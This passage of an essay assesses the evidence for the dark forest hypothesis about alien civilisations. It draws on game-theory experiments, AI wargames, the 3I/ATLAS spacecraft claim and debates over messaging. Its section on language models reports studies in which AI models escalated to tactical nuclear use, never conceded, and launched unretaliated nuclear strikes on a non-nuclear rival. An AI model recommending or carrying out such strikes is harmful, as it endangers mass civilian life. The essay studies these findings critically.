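| 50 | 8 | 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

In all but one case, players started taking the risk at a lower value of Y than the theory predicts, which brought them closer to the best outcome for the group. They came closest when everyone knew Y. But the theory correctly predicted that this cut-off would rise when the safe option paid more and when success required more people.

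For civilisations, this supports claims about the direction of an effect more than claims about outcomes. It is reasonable to expect more reliable weapons to make first strikes more tempting, but much less safe to conclude that two particular civilisations will fight because striking is risk-dominant. In the last row, where Y was 60, players should have stayed safe according to the theory, but they generally took the risk and succeeded.

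But the stakes were tiny. A player whose gamble failed lost the safe payoff, worth between about 4 and 13 euro cents, and could try again in the next round. A civilisation that trusted the wrong neighbour might not survive to try again. Other experiments gave less encouraging results. Heinemann and colleagues cite one in which players settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in that game was also the most cautious. In another series, pairs reached the best equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had succeeded together in an easier version. This is mildly encouraging for two civilisations that are alone, but less so if many others are involved.

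Some experiments model the decision to strike more closely. In Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014), two players build up earnings over many rounds, and either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, most of its future income and the power to strike back. The players showed no pure nastiness but strongly feared it in each other, and mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. Simunovic's *The Preemptive Strike Game* found that people will sometimes pay to attack because they see a need to defend themselves, even though they would do better to stay passive. So the Hobbesian trap occurs among humans, including some who have no good reason to expect an attack.

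In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) ran an experiment in which a declining power could accept a rising power's offer or fight before the balance of power shifted. Players fought less often when the shift was smaller, just as Ou's simulated civilisations struck less often when their capabilities didn't suddenly jump. They also fought less often when the rising power could commit itself, when the players could communicate, and when they met repeatedly. The dark forest argument assumes that civilisations can do little or none of this. The experiment therefore supports the argument's logic, but also shows that its conclusion depends heavily on that assumption.

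### Language models as stand-ins

AI language models let researchers observe players that aren't human. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered several of them in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 3 points each and two defectors got 1 each, while a lone defector got 5 and its opponent got nothing. The models knew the fixed probability that a match would end after each round. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least one half.

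When the game had a 10% chance of ending, Google's model cooperated in 85% of its moves and OpenAI's in 88%. When the chance was 75%, defection was the better choice, but OpenAI's model cooperated 95.7% of the time, compared with only 2.2% for Google's.

The tournament also had a form of natural selection, in which high-scoring strategies gained copies and low-scoring ones lost them. In the 75% condition, Google's model grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and OpenAI's died out. Selection can therefore make a population behave as game theory predicts even if some of its original members did not. But Payne and Alloui-Cros deliberately made the selection strong and ran this condition only once.

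Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. In each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action was replaced knew that this was an accident.

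In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing.

The outcome depended heavily on which models were playing, so the games do not clearly confirm that fear and rivalry lead to war. In one scenario, about the credibility of an alliance, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini escalated to the threat of a strategic nuclear strike within 16 turns. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without either using a nuclear weapon. GPT-5.2 also lost every game that had no deadline and won 75% of those that had one, because it escalated much further when time was running out. The scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.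 Predictions based on the situation alone would have missed most of these differences.

The results also depend on how researchers ask the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to 151 scenarios. In the escalation scenarios, each model threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of its answers, but no model chose to use them in more than 1.9%. These models were advising on single decisions instead of trying to win a long contest. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea.

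*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested a situation more like the simulated forest in which strong civilisations kill weak ones. Each model advised a nuclear power whose rival had no nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. Even when the nuclear power was already far ahead, four of the nine models launched in every English run. The models were told that the leadership expected to win but nothing about casualties, which may have encouraged them to launch.

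Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Touchent then gave it the English prompt with an added instruction about which language to reason in. With the same payoffs, it launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese has more words and associations that connect nuclear weapons with their victims, but could not inspect the training data to check.

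### Why the models are not a second sample of minds

AI models learn from human writing, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about minds in general than the behaviour of an independently developed mind would be. Suppose human behaviour triples the odds that intelligent agents everywhere strike first out of fear. If an independent kind of mind did the same, that might triple the odds again, for a total factor of nine. But if AI models strike first because they learned to from human writing, they would do so whatever minds elsewhere are like, and the total factor would still be three.

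Touchent's result suggests that the models depend on human writing in this way. Payne also attributes their strategic skill to that writing, and mentions that Cold War authors often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Developers change the models further by rewarding answers that people prefer. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier set of wargames in which every model escalated, and the one without this training escalated most. Differences between models may therefore reflect their developers' decisions.

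An early attempt to simulate aliens shows how circular such tests can be. In 2024, *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, by Xue, Jin and colleagues, described CosmoAgent, a program in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 makes decisions for civilisations that start out pacifist, militarist or isolationist. Xue and colleagues programmed the militarists to annihilate weaker neighbours, and when they did, called the result empirical support for Hawking's warnings about sending signals into space. One militarist civilisation, called Three Body, said it was arming itself to survive in "this dark forest universe", a phrase that must have come from the model's training or its instructions.

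CosmoAgent's test of communication delays is more informative, because the program did not determine the result. With up-to-date information, militarists declared war as soon as they met another civilisation. When the information was old, they still attacked weaker civilisations directly, but prepared for war first if a neighbour seemed at least as advanced as they were. The delay changed 62% of the militarists' public actions under GPT-4 and 37% under GPT-3.5, so the choice of model mattered here too.

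We can learn more from disagreement among models than from agreement. If someone claims that any intelligent agent in a certain position would strike, a model that doesn't strike is a counterexample, even if it learned only from humans. A defender could reply that the claim is only about rational agents, and that a model which keeps cooperating until it dies out isn't rational. That reply is reasonable, but it limits the claim to civilisations that reason according to game theory, and we don't know how many do.

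Agents that learned in simulated worlds without any human text would be a more independent sample, although people would still have designed the worlds and decided what to reward.

### When astronomers knew one planetary system

Until the 1990s, astronomers knew of only one planetary system around a Sun-like star, our own. It has small, rocky planets near the Sun and giants farther out. Theorists had a good explanation: giant planets form where it is cold enough for ice to add to the solid material. Most astronomers expected other systems to be similar. In 1995, Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced that a planet with at least about half Jupiter's mass was orbiting the star 51 Pegasi every 4.2 days, whereas Jupiter takes 12 years to orbit the Sun.

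This discovery disproved the assumption that our solar system's arrangement, which physics allows, must be the usual one. The discovery was still consistent with the known laws of physics. The new planet obeyed the same gravity as Jupiter, and theorists had already worked out that a young planet can drift towards its star by interacting with the surrounding gas. In 1952, the astronomer Otto Struve had suggested that giant planets might orbit very close to their stars and that someone should look for them.

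Some premises, such as the speed of light and the need to get rid of waste heat, are like the law of gravity and should apply to every civilisation. But what a civilisation wants, how it treats strangers and how long it lasts are more like the arrangement of the planets. One example shows that an arrangement is possible, but not how much others vary.

The astronomers of 1994 had an advantage over anyone who predicts alien behaviour today, because physics limits what planets can do and planets don't have aims. Game theory might similarly limit what civilisations do, but it predicts very little until someone specifies what the players want. The astronomers could also correct their mistake fairly quickly, because they went on to find thousands of planets.

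The parallel gives no reason to expect aliens to be friendlier or more hostile than we are. The planet around 51 Pegasi wasn't typical, which fits Kipping's point that first detections tend to be unusual. Planets between the Earth and Neptune in size turned out to be far more common than planets like that one, and the Solar System has none.

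## Standards of evidence for belief and for action

An argument about unobserved civilisations can be valid at every step and still give little reason to believe its conclusion. How much belief the conclusion deserves depends on which of these standards the argument meets.

| Standard | What it requires | Something that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The claim contradicts neither itself nor known physics | Aliens keep the Earth as a wildlife preserve |
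| Conditional proof | The claim follows from stated premises | Ou's threshold for striking first |
| Robustness | The claim holds for a wide range of prior beliefs | An empty Galaxy would be no great surprise |
| Distinctive prediction | If the claim is true, astronomers should see something that rival explanations give no reason to expect | Sleeping civilisations keep galaxies from colliding |
| Confirmation | Astronomers look for that thing and find it | No claim about alien conduct so far |

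The claim that the observable universe may well be empty fails the third standard. If we assume much less uncertainty about how life begins, an empty Galaxy is still unsurprising in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model, but an empty observable universe becomes very unlikely.

The standards aren't quite a ladder, because a guess with no argument behind it can still make a distinctive prediction.

A machine-checked proof reaches only the second standard. Ou checked the theorems of *Dark Forest Theory* in Lean, so we can be confident that they follow from their premises. But Lean doesn't test the premises. It would accept a theorem about civilisations whose strikes always work and another about civilisations whose strikes never do, even though the two would lead to opposite advice. Lean would also have accepted the runaway chain of suspicion that Ou later withdrew, because the mistake was in an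 assumption. Checking is still useful because it lets critics concentrate on the premises.

### Grading a detection

Astronomers have their own graded standards for claims to have found life. In 2021 James Green and colleagues at NASA proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale, which has seven levels:

1. Scientists detect a possible sign of life.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show that life could produce the signal in that environment.
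4. They show that no known non-biological process plausibly could.
5. They find a second, independent sign.
6. New observations rule out alternatives that others proposed after the announcement.
7. Follow-up observations find behaviour that the biological explanation predicts.

Most of these levels are about avoiding false alarms. *Life on the Edge* (Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne, 2025) uses simple probability to explain why. Suppose that one planet in 1,000 has life, and that a certain gas appears on half of the planets with life and 1% of those without. A planet with the gas has only about a 5% chance of having life. If the gas appeared on every planet with life, the chance would still be only 9%. If it appeared on half of the planets with life, as before, but on only one lifeless planet in 10,000, the chance would be 83%.

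Astronomers rate possible signals from a civilisation on the Rio scale, which runs up to 10. Forgan, Wright and colleagues (2018) revised it in *Rio 2.0*. The score is a number for how much the discovery would matter, multiplied by the probability that the signal really comes from extraterrestrial intelligence. *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1* (2021) applied the scale to a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri. The estimated probability was 0.00001, so the score was zero. According to the paper, the scale gives little information about signals like this one because it hardly distinguishes between scores below 1.

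Neither scale can grade the dark forest argument, since both need a detection to work on. Arthur and colleagues also point out that scientists can model what a lifeless planet would produce, because the same physics applies everywhere, but know very little about what alien life must do. Grading a detection depends mostly on knowing what lifeless planets produce, while deciding whether civilisations hide or trade requires the missing knowledge about alien life. If a signal scored 10, we would know that somebody sent it, but we might still not know whether the sender was friendly, careless or setting a trap.

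### Explanations nobody has thought of

In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet, and observers found Neptune almost exactly there. In 1859 he inferred another unknown planet from an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet didn't exist. The correct explanation was general relativity, which nobody would think of for another half-century.

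The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated its rivals, but they can eliminate only the rivals they know about. In 2023 Peter Vickers and colleagues applied the problem to signs of life. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026) cites the 2023 work as showing how unconceived alternatives limit confidence in a claimed detection. This limit is why level 4 of the NASA scale mentions only *known* processes and why the scale includes level 6.

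Suppose an object initially had a one in 1,000 chance of being artificial, and an artificial object would certainly look as this one does. Astronomers have ruled out every natural explanation they can think of. If there was also a 5% chance that the object belonged to some unknown natural class, and one in ten objects in that class would look like this, the probability that it is artificial is only about 17%.

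The problem is worse for theories of behaviour. A chemist can search systematically for reactions that produce a gas, but no such procedure exists for listing aliens' possible motives. In 1975 Hart went through the behavioural explanations he knew of, and nobody proposed aestivation until 2017. Anyone who had divided all their belief among the explanations on his list would have given aestivation a probability of zero.

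### Does a visit need extraordinary evidence?

Lane argues that the hypothesis that aliens are present on Earth needs no extraordinary evidence. On this view, a claim needs such evidence if it contradicts well-established science or is highly improbable for some other reason. A hidden alien presence contradicts nothing we know. Lane also thinks it isn't highly improbable, because life probably begins easily, and instrumental goals and the dark forest argument both give a civilisation reasons to come here and hide.

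Lane is right that scientists shouldn't dismiss the hypothesis without looking at the evidence, but the case for giving it a respectable prior is weak. Lane cites an estimate of at least 2.8 million possible civilisations in the Galaxy. This estimate assumes that life on suitable planets produces a civilisation within 5 billion years. The arguments about motives meet the second standard at best.

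Even a generous prior wouldn't help much with any particular sighting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that hidden probes are watching the Earth and that, if they are, they cause one strange sighting in 10,000. The chance that a probe caused a given sighting is then one in 100,000. To bring that to even odds, the evidence would have to be about 100,000 times as probable if a probe caused the sighting as if something else did, which most people would call extraordinary. The general hypothesis that probes are watching starts at 10%, so it needs a likelihood ratio of only 9 to reach even odds, as Lane might point out. But one more sighting wouldn't provide that, because in a world that already produces thousands, another is hardly more probable with the probes than without them. Lane also expects the probes to conceal themselves, which would make a sighting even weaker evidence for them.

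### The case of 3I/ATLAS

On 1 July 2025 a survey telescope in Chile discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object seen in the Solar System. Later that month, in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?*, Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb (2025) asked whether it might be a spacecraft, and possibly a hostile one. They argued that if it was a working spacecraft, it was more likely to be hostile than friendly, because the dark forest hypothesis would explain why searches for alien civilisations had found nothing. They also called the paper largely a teaching exercise and said that 3I/ATLAS was by far most likely to be a natural object, probably a comet.

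Their evidence was mostly a list of coincidences. The object's orbit lay within 5 degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit, which they gave a probability of 0.2%. They put the chance that an object on this path would pass so close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter at 0.005%. They gave a probability of 7% to its being behind the Sun as seen from Earth when it was nearest the Sun, which would be a good moment to brake unobserved. It also seemed too large for an asteroid, and nobody had yet detected gas coming from it.

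The product of the three probabilities is 7 in a billion. If an alien craft were certain to show all three coincidences, seeing them would raise a prior probability of one in a million to over 99%. Hibberd and colleagues rightly didn't draw that conclusion. They had chosen the coincidences after seeing the orbit, and a different orbit would have had different ones. For example, the chance that at least three of the eight planets are as well placed as Venus, the least well placed of their three, is about 0.8%, roughly 160 times their figure for those three planets. There is also no reason to think that an alien craft would be certain to take this route. They explain the object's distance from the Earth as caution, but a close approach would have looked at least as suspicious.

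The paper did make predictions, however. If the object or something it released was going to intercept the Earth, the best time to arrive was between 21 November and 5 December 2025. If it was heading for Jupiter under gentle thrust, it would need an acceleration, beyond that due to gravity, of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ astronomical units per day squared, scaled to the Earth's distance from the Sun. (An astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.)

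On 30 November, 3I/ATLAS was 1.9 astronomical units from the Hubble Space Telescope, and nothing is known to have arrived in its place. Hui, Jewitt and colleagues (2026) report an extra acceleration of about 4.8 × 10⁻⁸ in the same units in *Nucleus and Postperihelion Activity of Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, which is about 1,200 times too weak for the trip to Jupiter. They estimate that the solid nucleus has a radius of 1.3 kilometres, whereas Hibberd and colleagues had used 10 kilometres. Other observers had found that the object released carbon dioxide far from the Sun, and then mainly water vapour as it got closer.

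Two radio searches also looked for narrow signals that only technology produces. Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, found none above 10 to 110 watts, depending on the frequency. Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues (2025), in *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, ruled out a steady transmitter in the bands they covered that broadcast equally in all directions at more than 0.1 watts, about a tenth of a mobile phone's power.

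The spacecraft hypothesis meets the standard of consistency, since a light enough sail could have accelerated as required. It partly meets the second standard, because the orbital calculations show what a craft would have to do to reach each planet, but nothing in the paper derives a hostile visit from the dark forest. A civilisation that wanted to stay hidden would also have had little reason to send something so easy to see. The hypothesis fails the third standard, since even those who proposed it needed only an ordinary prior to reject it. It met the fourth, which most claims about aliens do not, but failed the fifth.

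The comet explanation did better. Escaping gas pushes a comet like a weak rocket, so the amount of gas and the acceleration together give an estimate of its mass, as *Inferring the mass and size of 3I/ATLAS from its non-gravitational acceleration* (2026) explains. Hui and colleagues found that the size implied by this method matched their estimate from Hubble images. The acceleration alone would not have been enough to support the explanation. *Nongravitational Motion of 3I/ATLAS Far from the Sun* (2026) finds that measurements of the object's position are much better evidence that the acceleration is real than they are of its cause.

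A believer could still say the gas was a disguise. Hibberd and colleagues mention a novel by Stanisław Lem in which a human ship, disguised as a comet with a false crust and jets of gas, enters an alien system. If we allow that explanation, hardly any observation of a comet could count against the hypothesis, and it goes back to meeting only the first standard.

The failure is very weak evidence about the dark forest in general, because the argument never implied that this particular object was a weapon. Someone who believed the argument in June 2025 had no reason to change their mind in December.

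### Acting without believing

It was still reasonable to point telescopes at 3I/ATLAS. Sheikh and colleagues used about seven hours of observing time, and the object was leaving the solar system for good. If an observation uses resources worth c and a discovery would be worth V, looking is worthwhile when the chance of a discovery is above c/V, which can be very small. The level of evidence needed to justify an action therefore varies with c and V.

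Szocik and Loeb make a similar distinction in defending the Loeb Scale, which grades interstellar objects from plainly natural to confirmed technology. They say that its levels show how much further study an object deserves, not how likely it is to be artificial. *The Loeb Scale* (2025) put 3I/ATLAS at level 4, where alien technology becomes a formal candidate, partly because it seemed to be about 20 kilometres across and showed no gas. Both reasons later proved wrong. Szocik and Loeb say that special priority should end once natural explanations account for the observations, and by that rule it should have ended for 3I/ATLAS.

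### Whether to send messages

Sending a message to the stars is a harder decision than looking at a comet, because nobody can take the message back. Opponents can make a good case without claiming that aliens are probably hostile. If a transmission has a one in a billion chance of causing human extinction, the expected toll is eight deaths among people alive today, before counting future generations. A few enthusiasts with a large dish would impose this risk on everyone else. Waiting also has little downside. For a star 100 light years away, a ten-year delay adds only 5% to the minimum 200-year wait for a reply.

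The best case for sending a message is that silence doesn't protect us. The Earth's atmosphere has shown signs of life for perhaps 2 billion years, and our radio and television signals have been leaking into space for about a century. A civilisation that can cross interstellar space to harm us can presumably build a telescope good enough to find us. The message is therefore dangerous only if someone is able to attack but wouldn't notice us without it. Contact might also bring knowledge that helps us survive, and it can't begin if every civilisation waits for another to send first.

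That argument is strong but incomplete. A civilisation might know that Earth has life and take no interest until it learned that the life had built transmitters. A civilisation unable to travel to Earth could also send a hostile reply, such as instructions for a harmful machine.

Past messages have probably made little difference. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) calculates that a civilisation with radio telescopes like ours could read Cosmic Call 1, a message sent in 1999, only from within 3 light years. It could detect the signal's energy, but not read the message, out to about 108 light years. With a much larger telescope, these distances become 19 and 648 light years. The dispute is therefore mainly about more powerful future transmissions.

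Existing rules don't settle how much evidence belief or action requires. The International Academy of Astronautics adopted principles in 1989, updated them in 2010, and had a further revision ready for discussion in 2025. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), these principles concern what scientists should do if they may have detected an extraterrestrial civilisation.

The chance that a message would destroy us and the chance that it would save us are both tiny, and we have no theory of alien behaviour good enough to judge which is larger. The case for waiting rests instead on the fact that a message cannot be recalled and would affect people who have not consented to it, which holds whatever aliens are like. But those who want to wait should specify what they are waiting for, such as an international decision or a survey of the target stars, because a delay with no end condition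 is in effect a permanent ban.

### Scenarios instead of predictions

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, try to prepare for contact without predicting how it would go. They sort possible outcomes into beneficial, neutral and harmful, and divide the harmful ones by whether the aliens intend harm. They give no probabilities, and warn that the large number of harmful scenarios doesn't make harm likely.

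How aliens would treat us depends largely on what they value. "Selfish" civilisations care only about their own interests, while "universalist" ones give equal weight to the same good wherever it occurs. Even a universalist civilisation might act against us if it valued all life equally and thought that we threatened other species.

Baum and colleagues hope that thinking through many scenarios will help people recognise the pattern of a real encounter even if the details differ. This partly answers the problem of unconceived alternatives. The true scenario may not be among them, but people who have considered thirty scenarios are probably less likely to insist on a wrong one than people who have considered two.

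The method is most useful when one action works well in nearly every scenario. For example, Baum and colleagues advise against sending details of human biology early on, and suggest starting with mathematics. Waiting to describe our cells loses us very little if the aliens are friendly, and withholds information they could use in a weapon if they are hostile. Listening also works reasonably well in most cases.

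Transmitting is better than staying silent in some scenarios and worse in others, so choosing requires some view of how likely those scenarios are, or a rule for deciding without one. A rule of avoiding the worst outcome doesn't help, because either choice could lead to extinction. A message might attract an attacker, but if we stay silent we might miss a warning that would have saved us.

### Aliens and the value of preventing extinction

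In 2025 Maxime Riché used estimates of how common alien civilisations are to argue that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, should change their priorities on Earth. Longtermists often hold that human extinction would be especially bad because it would leave the resources of space unused. Riché replies that other civilisations would use most of those resources anyway.

Riché's best guess is that others would eventually take 84% of the resources that a spacefaring human civilisation would have used, or 64% on a more cautious estimate. Riché also assumes that they would create 90% as much value from the same resources. The best guess then implies that about 75% of the value would survive our extinction. If so, preventing a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic from ending humanity is worth only about a quarter as much as it seemed, and making sure that any civilisation we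 do send into space has good values becomes relatively more important.

A misaligned AI that killed everyone and spread through space would take resources that a better civilisation might have used. Riché therefore suggests work to make such an AI less likely to expand, for example by training early systems not to want to colonise space.

The logic is valid, so the argument meets the second standard, but it doesn't meet the third. The 84% depends on a form of evidential decision theory, in which we treat our choice as settling what our exact copies elsewhere will do. Universes with more civilisations contain more copies of us, so they get more weight in the decision. Riché finds that if we count only what our choice causes, the claim about resources is mostly wrong and can probably be ignored. Riché suggests that someone unsure which decision theory is right should still follow the evidential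 one, because more is at stake if it is right, but this argument is no stronger here than it was for evidential cooperation.

The 90% is even less secure. Riché argues for it partly on the grounds that if we can't say how alien values differ from ours, we should expect similar results on average. But someone who cares about friendship or freedom from suffering has no reason to think that a random civilisation would produce as much of either as our descendants would. If others produced only a tenth as much of what we value, the value of preventing extinction would fall by about 8% instead of 75%.

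One reader objected that nobody should redirect large donations because of something so speculative. Another replied that an effect isn't zero just because we can't estimate it well. Both seem right, and the second point is a reason to keep studying the question. But it doesn't justify cutting work on pandemics by three quarters, especially since, as Riché accepts, the reasons to do that work for the sake of people alive now are unaffected.
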